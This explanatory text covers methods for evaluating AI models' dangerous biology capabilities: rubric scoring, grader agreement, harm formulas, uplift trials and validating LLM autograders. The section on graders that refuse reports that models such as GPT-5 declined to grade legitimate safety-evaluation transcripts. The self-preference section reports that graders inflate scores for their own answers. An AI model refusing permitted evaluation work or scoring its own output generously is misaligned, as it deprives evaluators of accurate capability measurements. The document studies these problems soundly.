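(0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) / 10 = 36%

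If scoring stops at the first missed step, someone who misses only the second step scores 10%, and someone who misses only the last scores 90%. This rule makes sense if the score is meant to show how far an unaided person would get. But it is a poor measure of what the participant learned, and it ignores the chance that they would notice the gap and fill it.

A single score also doesn't show why a plan failed or how much the result depended on the team. None of RAND's groups produced a plan that the graders thought likely to succeed, but Walsh points out that the plans may have failed for different reasons, and knowing those reasons would help anyone designing safeguards. RAND also added a group with a lot of experience with language models, which scored almost twice as high on average as the comparable groups. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

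OpenAI's finding also depended on a statistical correction that set a stricter threshold for significance. Walsh writes that without it, the chatbot's help would have counted as statistically significant. Researchers use such corrections because a study that compares many scores will probably find a difference in one of them by chance. A tester can avoid much of the argument over corrections by naming one main score before grading starts.

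### Agreement between graders

If two experts grade the same answers independently, their agreement gives some idea of how much a score depends on the grader. The percentage of answers on which they agree is easy to calculate but can overstate how reliable the grading is, since two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers to the yeast question pass or fail. The first passes 80, the second passes 75, and they agree on 85. Then both must have passed 70 answers and failed 15, while only the first passed another 10 and only the second passed the remaining 5.

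| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

If the two graders' decisions were unrelated, they would both pass an answer 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time and both fail it 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 65% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

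*κ* = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.57 is "moderate". This is a fairer summary than 85% because, as the table shows, at least one grader thought 30 of the answers would not work, but both graders failed only 15 of those. With 100 answers, the estimate is also imprecise, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77.

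Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad. If two graders each pass 95 of 100 answers and agree on 90, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. If they each pass 50 and agree on 90, kappa is 0.8. A tester should therefore publish all four counts from the table of the two graders' pass and fail decisions.

When graders score on a scale, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement in a similar way and can be used with more than two graders.

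High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right. Two biologists who trained in the same laboratory may share a mistaken belief about yeast, and graders who follow a detailed rubric will repeat any errors in it. Discussing answers before scoring can also lead graders to agree on a wrong score. Graders should therefore record their scores separately, then discuss the answers they scored differently. The tester can use the agreed scores as the result and calculate agreement from the original ones.

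RAND had three doctoral-level biologists grade every answer in BioTAQ (Biology Techniques and Questions), which grew out of Persaud and colleagues' work. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes BioTAQ as 48 questions, each with an answer from Mistral-7B, a small language model. Each question has its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. Dev and colleagues averaged the biologists' scores and checked automated graders against the averages.

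Because questions have different numbers of criteria, the tester should decide before seeing the scores whether to weight questions or criteria equally. Both options are valid. Weighting questions equally gives the criterion in a one-item question as much influence as all 22 in the longest one, while weighting criteria equally lets the longest questions dominate the result.

Averaging three graders' scores reduces the effect of one person's strictness or carelessness, but it can also hide a fatal error. If two graders give an answer 18 points out of 20 and a third, who has noticed that the broth is too hot, gives it 0, the average is still 12. The third grader is right, and the other two would probably agree if asked. Graders should therefore discuss large gaps between their scores before averaging them. Dev and colleagues warn against treating human grades as a gold standard.

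Using Mistral-7B may limit what BioTAQ can show about how experts grade. A small model's mistakes are often obvious, and graders who agree about them may disagree much more when a current model writes a fluent answer with one error in the middle.

### SciHazard's harm score

Experts may disagree because they are answering different questions. Li and colleagues asked three doctoral candidates to grade answers to 173 hazardous questions. The graders gave each answer an overall harm score, as well as separate scores for executability (how complete and workable the instructions were) and net-new risk (how much the answer added to what is publicly available).

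| Judgment | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Overall harm | 0.568 |
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |

Each expert probably weighed the two qualities differently, which is the explanation Li and colleagues give. One may consider a complete recipe harmful even if it is in textbooks, while another may worry more about a new idea with half of the details missing. With separate scores, they can agree about each quality without agreeing about which matters more. The comparison is imperfect because the overall scale had five levels and the others had four, and the graders always gave the overall score last. But a gap this large is a good reason to avoid asking experts for one overall impression.

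SciHazard then combines the parts by formula:

*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

*H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. *E* and *N* are executability and net-new risk, each from 1 to 4. If a question has a severity of 4 and the model's answer has an executability of 3 and a net-new risk of 1, the answer scores 4 × 1 × (3 + 1)/8 = 2.

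For automated scoring, a language model writes a ten-item checklist for each question. Some items are "blockers", which resemble the required steps in the yeast rubric. If an answer fails a blocker, a fixed rule gives it a low provisional score for executability, but a separate language model then reviews the answer and may change that score. Even if the executability score stays low, an unworkable answer with a lot of new information (*E* = 1, *N* = 4) scores the same overall as a complete textbook recipe (*E* = 4, *N* = 1), because the formula adds *E* and *N*. The blocker also affects only half of the sum, which may be one reason scores fell by only 27% when Li and colleagues made procedures unworkable.

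The lowest scores are odd too, because a useless answer to a question of severity 5 gets 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, more than the best possible answer to a question of severity 1. The combined score therefore partly measures how alarming the question is. Three language models set the severity by majority vote, with human experts deciding ties, and all the graders' combined scores use the same value. The graders can't disagree about severity, which probably helps explain why their agreement is highest on the combined score, at 0.832.

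Multiplying by *R* combines a model's willingness to answer with its capability. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions and averaged 0.597 overall, while GPT-5.4 refused 18.8% and averaged 1.440. On the questions they answered, o3 averaged 3.372 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.783, though this comparison is rough because they answered different questions. A reader who saw only the overall averages would think o3 was safer without knowing how much of that depended on its refusals. Reporting *R*, *E* and *N* separately avoids this problem.

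### The Beam trial

The planning trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* combined several of these methods. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. None had a scientific education, and none had studied beyond the undergraduate level. Outside specialists and the firm Nemesys Insights wrote a rubric with 14 pass-or-fail indicators and weighted them by importance. The indicators counted for 80% of the final score, and the plan's progress through the sequence of stages counted for the rest.

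The yeast answer shows how mild that penalty for a broken sequence is. If progress means the share of steps completed before the first failure, the answer scores 20% for progress because it completes two of ten steps. Its composite score is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20%, or 64%, even though the yeast dies. An evaluator could give more weight to progress, and the report notes that clients may adjust the balance. They should do so before grading, because a developer that can set the weights afterwards can pick the ones that give the result it wants.

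In the trial itself the weights hardly mattered, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

Twenty results are too few to support the report's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. They do support the narrower claim that most novices with five hours and one of these models will make little progress on such a plan, but they don't rule out that a substantial minority would make more. One of the ten Kimi users scored 56, and the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 0.3% to 45%. No Beam user came close to 56, but with ten participants the true proportion could still be as high as 31%.

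Treating the 56 as an outlier also makes little sense in a study of whether a novice could get dangerously far. One extreme result is a nuisance when estimating average benefit, but here it is the result that most needs explaining. The participant may have been unusually able, Kimi K3 may have been unusually helpful in that session, or the grader may have been generous. Only one expert graded the plans, so we can't tell whether graders would agree, though a second expert could have read all 20 at modest cost.

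The trial also does not show that Beam is the safer model. If the two models were equally useful, the highest score would come from the Kimi group half the time. The report presents the difference only as evidence of a slight advantage in the tested setting.

The rubric gave no partial credit, so a participant who nearly met several indicators got zero, the same as one who met none. Partial credit would have made it easier to see whether a later model brings novices closer to meeting the indicators. The rubric's writers also left out several key indicators so that the rubric itself wouldn't be hazardous, which means even a perfect score wouldn't show that a plan was complete. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than the rubric's 14 indicators suggest.

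### Keeping grading material secret and checking it

A rubric for a hazardous task can be more dangerous than the question, because it is in effect a corrected answer with the essential steps marked. To limit this risk, Dev and colleagues withheld their biology questions and rubrics, though they published their code and their rubrics for student essays and for a public safety benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. Ackerman and colleagues supplied no model answers with their questions, which they say makes it less hazardous for the questions to name real pathogens. They also withheld the name of the model they tested, because it refused so little.

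If a rubric omits reference answers, each grader judges correctness from memory, and two graders may apply different standards without knowing it. Nobody grades a key indicator that the rubric leaves out. It seems better to write the complete rubric and restrict who can read it.

The rubric's writers, the graders and someone who checks their work need the whole rubric. Staff who recruit participants or run the sessions can usually do without it, and those who train the model should not have it, because the answers could end up in the training data. An evaluator can reduce the risk further by giving each specialist only the items in their own field. But then no one may notice when two stages that are each correct don't fit together, so at least one trusted person should read all of each answer.

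McCaslin and colleagues set out what a developer can publish about a test without giving away its contents. Under their standard, the developer should report how it created and checked the grading criteria, who the graders were, how they worked and how well they agreed. It should also publish a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary, and say whether the sample is typical. In their invented example, the developer states that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and replaces whole sections of the answer with their approximate length, so a reader can at least see how much detail the test demands.

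Developers differ in how much they disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with this standard. It covers only companies that were already among the most open, because some others had published no report on their leading model, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

Outside reviewers could check much more if developers published the marks without the text. A table with one row per answer and one column per numbered item, showing each grader's ones and zeros, contains no biological information. Anyone could use it to recalculate the scores, margins of error and kappa, see which items the graders disagreed on, and test whether different weights would change the conclusion. Before grading, the developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the rubric, which is a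 short code calculated from the file. An authorised inspector could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the rubric after seeing the results.

A developer could check its graders by having them also grade a harmless companion task, such as answers about yeast. It could publish those answers, the rubric and the marks in full, so that other biologists could judge whether the graders are strict, lenient or careless. The graders may behave differently with hazardous material, where the methods are less familiar and fewer sources are available for checking answers.

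None of this can show that the secret rubric is correct. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a flawed evaluation can satisfy it. A specialist has to read the required steps to judge whether they are really necessary, so the independent body that receives the confidential material needs its own biologists and enough time to regrade a sample of the answers.

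## Checking an automated grader

Experts who need an hour or more per answer can't grade thousands of answers each time a developer finishes a new model. An autograder can do it in minutes for a few dollars, but it makes mistakes of its own, so testers who rely on one have to check how often it is wrong and whether its mistakes favour some models over others.

### How an autograder works

An autograder is an ordinary language model with a program around it. It grades an answer in four steps:

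1. The program copies the question, the rubric and the answer into a prompt template, which also tells the grading model how to reply.
2. It sends the prompt to the grading model, usually with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at or near zero.
3. The grading model writes a short justification and then a score in a fixed format.
4. The program finds the score in that reply and stores it.

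For the yeast question, the grading model might write that the answer involves adding yeast to boiling broth, and then mark the cooling item as failed. The program can put all ten rubric items in one prompt, or send a separate prompt for each and add up the results.

An automated grader can give a score that doesn't follow from its own justification. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a RAND paper on testing autograders, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did this on one benchmark, so they used another Claude model there.

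An autograder can grade only what is in the transcript it receives. In RAND's study of biological software, Lee and colleagues removed error messages and other program output from the transcripts before grading, because they wanted to assess the agents' planning. Grok 4 scored notably low on many items because it had returned very little of its reasoning. A failed item could mean that the agent skipped a step or that it took the step without writing it down.

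### Measuring the error

When experts and an autograder score the same answers on a scale, a common measure of the difference is the normalized mean absolute error:

error = Σ|*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ| / (*nR*)

Here *g*ᵢ is the autograder's score for answer *i*, *h*ᵢ is the experts' score, *n* is the number of answers and *R* is the range of the scale. Suppose the autograder's scores for four answers on a scale from 0 to 6 are off by 1, 0, 2 and 0 points. The average error is 0.75 points, which is 0.125 when divided by the range of 6. This division lets testers compare results from different scales.

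The measure does not show the direction of the errors. An autograder that scores three of four answers a point too high has the same error as one that scores some of those three a point too high and the others a point too low, but only the first consistently overstates the model's performance. A tester should therefore also report the average signed difference.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

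Dev and colleagues compared five ways of building an autograder:

- single rubric, which puts the instructions, the whole rubric and the answer in one prompt
- metaprompting, in which a language model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples
- list of items, which grades each rubric item in a separate call and adds up the results
- criteria decomposition, in which a model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria
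- DSPy prompt optimization, in which software tries variants of the prompt and keeps those with the lowest error on practice answers

The researchers used five grading models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Besides the 48 answers in BioTAQ, the models graded 235 school essays (PERSUADE), chatbots' answers to harmful requests (HarmBench), and 70 transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA). The researchers used the list of items only on the two biology sets and criteria decomposition only on the other two. The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1.

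| Method | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | PERSUADE | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.134 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.131 | 0.436 |
| List of items | 0.144 | 0.086 | not used | not used |
| Criteria decomposition | not used | not used | 0.136 | 0.235 |
| DSPy | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.469 |

The single rubric was the best method or close to it on all four sets. It was far better than Prometheus, a family of older open models trained for grading, which had errors of 0.286 on the essays and 0.346 on HarmBench. But small models did better on BioTAQ when they marked one item at a time, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. This is probably because small models struggle to keep track of many criteria in a single prompt.

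Criteria decomposition and DSPy, two of the more elaborate methods, probably did worse because they relied on artificial practice answers. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to match a target score, a second model graded it, and the researchers kept it only if the two scores matched. This would tend to remove borderline answers, the ones a grader most needs practice on. With GPT-4.1 mini, criteria decomposition had an error of about 0.09 on artificial essays and 0.142 on real ones. Dev and colleagues think both methods overfitted, meaning that they adapted to peculiarities of the practice answers.

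Metaprompting has a different weakness, which is that it can add rules that the experts' rubric doesn't contain. The rewritten essay rubric, for example, gives the lowest score to any essay of fewer than 50 words. Each added rule can make the grader disagree with the experts, although the overall effect on the essays was negligible. On HarmBench the rewritten rubric performed very badly. Four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437, which suggests that they gave almost every answer the same score.

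Something similar probably happened with DSPy on TwistDNA, where four models had an error of exactly 0.188. That error would look respectable on BioTAQ, but a grader could apparently achieve it on TwistDNA without reading the transcripts. Testers should therefore calculate the error from giving every answer the same score and compare the autograder's error with it.

### Non-experts and weak answers

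On BioTAQ, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric had an error of 0.120, compared with 0.187 for three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. Each assistant took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost 16 cents.

GPT-4.1's advantage in accuracy is less certain. In a simple regression, its error was 5.3 percentage points lower than the assistants', a statistically significant difference. Once the regression allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. The assistants' estimated error also dropped, from 0.187 to 0.137, so the adjusted comparison is probably between GPT-4.1 and one of the better assistants, not the average of all three. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only gaps of 8 points or more.

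Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need grades as good as an expert's. The earlier RAND autograder that BioTAQ was developed from appeared to match experts in preliminary checks, but Persaud and colleagues said that only a more rigorous study could settle the question. A useful comparison would measure how far each expert's grades are from the average of the other experts' grades, then how far the autograder's grades are from the same averages.

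The main problem with applying the BioTAQ result to current models is that Mistral-7B wrote the answers. An autograder can probably match the experts' scores on such weak answers largely by checking for missing content. Catching a single wrong temperature in a frontier model's answer requires knowledge of the biology or a rubric that specifies the right values. An error of 0.120 on Mistral's answers is weak evidence about how well GPT-4.1 would grade a frontier model.

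Other evidence suggests that some graders miss subtle faults. Dev, Sloan and colleagues took 16 transcripts of agents responding to harmful requests and made two altered versions of each, one that broke the rubric and one that satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 15 of the 16 satisfactory versions correctly but only 11 of the faulty ones. GPT-4o marked 14 of the faulty versions correctly, so not all graders share this weakness. However, 16 transcripts are too few to rank the graders with confidence.

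### A jury of graders

RAND's biological software study used juries of three autograders that decided each rubric item by majority vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

To choose the juries, Lee and colleagues built four small test sets from agents' transcripts. For each rubric item, a language model altered one transcript so that it should pass and another so that it should fail, and a biologist reviewed the results. The researchers then tried 14 candidate graders. They later ran each grader in the chosen juries ten times to check its consistency.

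| Transcripts | Number | Best single grader | Best jury | Chosen jury in the consistency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, fluorescent protein | 18 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Protein design, viral protein | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Second program, first viral protein | 16 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Second program, second viral protein | 16 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 62.5% |

The juries' lead over single graders in the first test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked each best jury using the same few transcripts on which they reported its accuracy. The 13 graders that marked the third set can form 286 different juries of three. If every grader had tossed a coin for each transcript, about 11 of those juries would still, on average, have got at least 12 of the 16 transcripts right, matching or beating the 75% in the table.

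Accuracy was lower on all four sets in the consistency test, as one would expect if luck had helped the winners. The comparison is rough, because RAND used one jury for both protein design sets even if another had done better on one of them. Luck also can't easily explain why GPT-5's accuracy on the second set fell from 83.3% in the first test to 66.7% in the consistency test, since it gave identical marks in all ten runs of the latter. Something such as the prompt or the model may have changed between the tests.

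The consistency test also showed that a grader can be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same marks every time on the third set, but its accuracy was 62.5%. GPT-5 Nano gave the same mark in all ten runs for only half of the transcripts in the fourth set. Agreement between the graders in a jury, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.077 to 0.605. Lee and colleagues point out that high agreement in a jury may come from shared mistakes. They used the juries only for supplementary results, and warned readers to allow for errors in the scores for the second program.

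### Length, layout and confident wording

An autograder may reward features of an answer that have nothing to do with whether it would work. Evaluators can test for this by changing such a feature, keeping the substance the same and checking whether the score changes. Dev, Sloan and colleagues did this by making answers longer or shorter, paraphrasing them, and adding blank lines, spaces or indentation. None of their four graders was reliable on every benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks where they changed the layout, layout changes disrupted the scores more than any other kind of edit.

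The graders were also less stable when scoring from 1 to 6 than when answering yes or no. Part of the difference comes from the measure, which counts a score one point off as a failure. Still, the difference is a reason to write rubrics as pass-or-fail items where the subject allows it.

*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a harsher test for length bias, which appends repeated sentences to an answer. The longer version contains nothing new and is worse to read, so a grader that prefers it is rewarding length.

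Neither set of tests varies how confident an answer sounds, though this could matter a lot for fluent answers that contain one fatal error. A tester can write two versions of the same wrong advice about yeast, one saying that the broth "should probably be fine" right after boiling and the other saying that it "is ready". Both should fail. If only the hesitant version fails, the autograder is responding to tone.

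### Preference for a grader's own family

Language models tend to score their own answers generously. This is hard to prove from scores alone, because a model's own answers may be better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks on which software can check each rubric item. When an answer failed an item, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the answer was their own. For example, a grader that wrongly passes 10% of failed items in other models' answers might wrongly pass more than 15% in its own.

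On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to move a model across a capability threshold. Combining several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to stop a grader from favouring its own answers. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of this bias. Graders may also favour other models that function similarly to themselves, as they did in research cited by *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

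BioTAQ couldn't show whether graders inflate scores for models from their own developer, because its answers came from Mistral and its graders from OpenAI and Anthropic. In RAND's software study, however, two of the three graders on the protein design jury came from OpenAI, and an OpenAI model was among the agents they graded. A tester can reduce the risk of bias by choosing graders from developers whose models aren't in the test. If that is impossible, the tester can compare the autograder's scores with expert grades on a sample from each model to see whether it inflates one model's scores more than another's.

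### Graders that refuse

Safety training can make a grader refuse to grade the answers that matter most. When Lee and colleagues tried their 14 candidate graders, GPT-5 refused to grade either set of transcripts for the second program, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one set. GPT-5 had been the most accurate single grader on the harmless fluorescent protein, so the researchers could not use their best grader on the more sensitive material.

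Refusals also interfere with checks on the autograder. Dev, Sloan and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to confirm that altered answers had the intended fault, and switched to the weaker GPT-4o mini when Gemini returned safety errors. On the agent transcripts, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 faulty versions by hand, mainly because of the safety guardrails in the model that made the alterations.

If a program records a grader's refusal as a score of zero, the tested model will look less capable where its answers are most hazardous. Leaving out the answers the grader refused to grade can have the same effect. An expert should grade these answers instead, or the tester can ask the grader's developer for a version that doesn't refuse. The tester should also report how many answers the grader refused to grade.

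### Correcting a pass rate

If the tester knows an autograder's error rates, simple arithmetic can correct the pass rate it reports. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If *p* is the observed pass rate, the corrected rate is

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the autograder passes 50% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the estimated true pass rate is (0.5 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If 43 of 100 answers are good, the autograder passes about 39 of them and wrongly passes about 11 of the 57 bad ones, for a total of about 50, which matches the observed rate.

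The formula comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to autograders and shows that uncorrected scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. In this example, a model that never gives a good answer would still pass 20% of the time, and one that always does would pass only 90% of the time. The uncorrected score is too high when the true pass rate is below 67% and too low when it is above.

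The correction adds uncertainty because the tester has to estimate the autograder's error rates from a sample that experts have also graded. Suppose the autograder marks 500 answers, and experts have graded another 100, of which 43 are good. The 95% margin of error on the corrected pass rate of 43% is about 12 percentage points, and even an unlimited number of automatic grades would only reduce it to about 10. The experts' pass rate on their 100 answers already has a margin of about 10 points, so with this formula the autograder would not make the estimate more precise.

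According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a corrected autograder can be more precise than the same number of expert grades if it is accurate enough. For a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the minimum accuracy under their formula is about 85%, and 85% is enough only when about half of the answers are good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

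A method called PPI++ makes better use of the expert grades. It adjusts the experts' pass rate based on the difference between the autograder's pass rates on the full set and on the experts' sample. In the same example, with experts grading a random sample of 100 of the tested model's answers and the autograder marking a very large number, the margin would be about 7 points. If the autograder is poor, the method gives it little weight and the estimate stays close to the experts' result.

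When a developer wants to rule out a capability, sensitivity matters most. Suppose an autograder passes none of 200 answers. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the true rate of good answers is probably below about 1.7%, but with a sensitivity of 0.2 it could be as high as 7.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for agents that carry out transactions over many turns, estimates that its grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that without human grades, a reported rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate.

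### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the error rates from the experts' sample also apply to the answers being corrected. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs from reviews of scientific papers, then used those rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs. The sample had no pairs from two human reviewers, and the paper calls its assumption that the rates apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

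Assuming that the autograder's error rates stay the same is riskier when a tester moves from a weak model to a strong one. Suppose the autograder has a specificity of 0.8 on answers with obvious mistakes, but only 0.6 on a new model's answers, which have subtler mistakes. If it passes 50% of the new model's answers, correcting for the old error rates gives a pass rate of 43%, while correcting for the new ones gives 20%.

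Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case when Mistral Large graded two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on general biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both results looked statistically significant.

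The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did considerably better with Qwen's. PPI++, with separate expert-style labels for each model, identified Gemma as the better model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. No correction is dependable when the grader is this poor. Both models were weak by current standards, so the size of the error may not be typical, but the case shows that shared error rates can badly distort a comparison.

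### A validation procedure

The tester should first fix the grading model's version, the prompt and the rubric, and decide what error rates are acceptable. A single rubric in one prompt is a sensible starting point. A tester who compares several prompts or juries should choose between them using one set of answers and measure accuracy on another, to avoid the selection problem in RAND's jury test.

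Next, two experts independently grade the same random sample of the tested model's answers without seeing the autograder's marks. The tester then compares those marks with the grades the experts agree on. The tester should calculate sensitivity and specificity for each required step as well as for the final verdict, because an autograder may be excellent at noticing missing steps but poor at checking temperatures. If good answers are rare, the tester can add more of them to estimate sensitivity, but should leave them out of the pass rate.

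A random sample may contain few subtle errors, so one of the experts should also plant a fatal error in copies of some answers that both experts passed. If the autograder catches 27 of 30, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. The expert should also make changes that don't affect correctness to other copies, such as lengthening an explanation or rearranging the layout, and check that the score stays the same. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so their detection rate shouldn't replace the specificity measured on real answers.

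The tester then runs the autograder several times on the same answers to see how often its grades change, and counts its refusals. If the autograder passes these checks, it can grade the full set. The tester then reports the raw and corrected pass rates with their margins of error. If the autograder fails, the experts' grades on the random sample are still a valid result.

When the grading model's developer updates it, the tester can check the new version on answers experts have already graded. A new model under test needs new expert grades, because its answers may contain different mistakes. A tester who can't afford that for every release can have experts grade a smaller sample and accept a wider margin of error, but shouldn't assume that last year's error rates still hold.

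## Testing whether scores predict what users achieve

A reliable grader can measure how good a model's answers are, but the capability thresholds in company policies concern what people could do with those answers. A high score shows that the model can answer questions someone else has framed well, if the test uses fixed questions, or that it gave one user good advice over several turns, if the test is a dialogue. Either way, the tester has to assume that other users would ask for the right advice, recognise it and carry it out. Testers can check this directly by giving the model to some people and not to others, and counting how many in each group complete the task.

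### How a trial measures uplift

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more motivated or capable ones might choose the model, and researchers could mistake the volunteers' motivation or ability for the model's effect. In good trials, researchers also register their main outcome in advance so that they can't pick the most striking one afterwards. Assessors don't know which group the work came from, and the analysis includes people who dropped out, because they may have left when they couldn't do the task.

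If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, there are three usual ways to state the uplift:

- the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- the risk ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀
- the odds ratio, [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

In the earlier pH meter example, the success rates were 70% and 55%, which gives a difference of 15 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.27 and an odds ratio of 1.9. All three describe the same result, but the odds ratio makes the effect sound much larger than the risk ratio does.

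### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. The study, by Scale AI and SecureBio, had two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, each doing some tasks with models and others with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or with only the internet. Those with models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

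In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The paper says they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but it labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the underlying accuracies fit that reading. The effect is still large, since even the lower end of the interval would raise accuracy from 5% to about 12%.

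On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Some of that lead may be due to the experts' limit of 15 to 30 minutes per question.

One long virology task showed no uplift. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given all participants the published paper behind the task, which they think removed much of the advantage of having a model. This is plausible because uplift is measured against the group without models, and that group already had the paper a model could have found. The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which is another possible explanation.

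Only ten people answered the written questions, which is a small sample of novices regardless of how many answers they gave. Some participants had experience evaluating or prompting models, so they may have got more out of the models than most novices would.

### When the model does better alone

Models often scored higher without the novices than the novices did with the models.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
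|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

A benchmark score therefore shows what help is available, and users may get much less of it. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and its user keeps a share *k* of the right answers and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones, the user's accuracy is

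*ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*

On the molecular biology test, *a* is 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%, so they kept about half of the right answers if they repaired no errors, and fewer if they repaired some. This estimate is rough, because 49.2% appears to be the best single model's score and the novices could not know which of their models was best.

The novices' caution may have lowered their scores. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that deferring to the models was associated with better scores. Checking a model's answer helps only if the user can tell whether it is right, and a novice who overrules a model that is usually right will lose more points than they gain.

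A developer trying to rule out a danger should therefore be wary of relying on novices' lower score, because users could close much of the gap just by learning to use the model better. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test by themselves, about twice what the novices scored with models from 2025.

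The model's own score isn't a strict upper limit on what novices achieve either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that interaction is more valuable on less structured tasks, but there are more mundane explanations. Some participants found the exam's questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The paper also lists the exam as single-choice but says that models answered the fixed questions in a multiple-response format. If the novices had to pick only one option, the models would have had a harder task.

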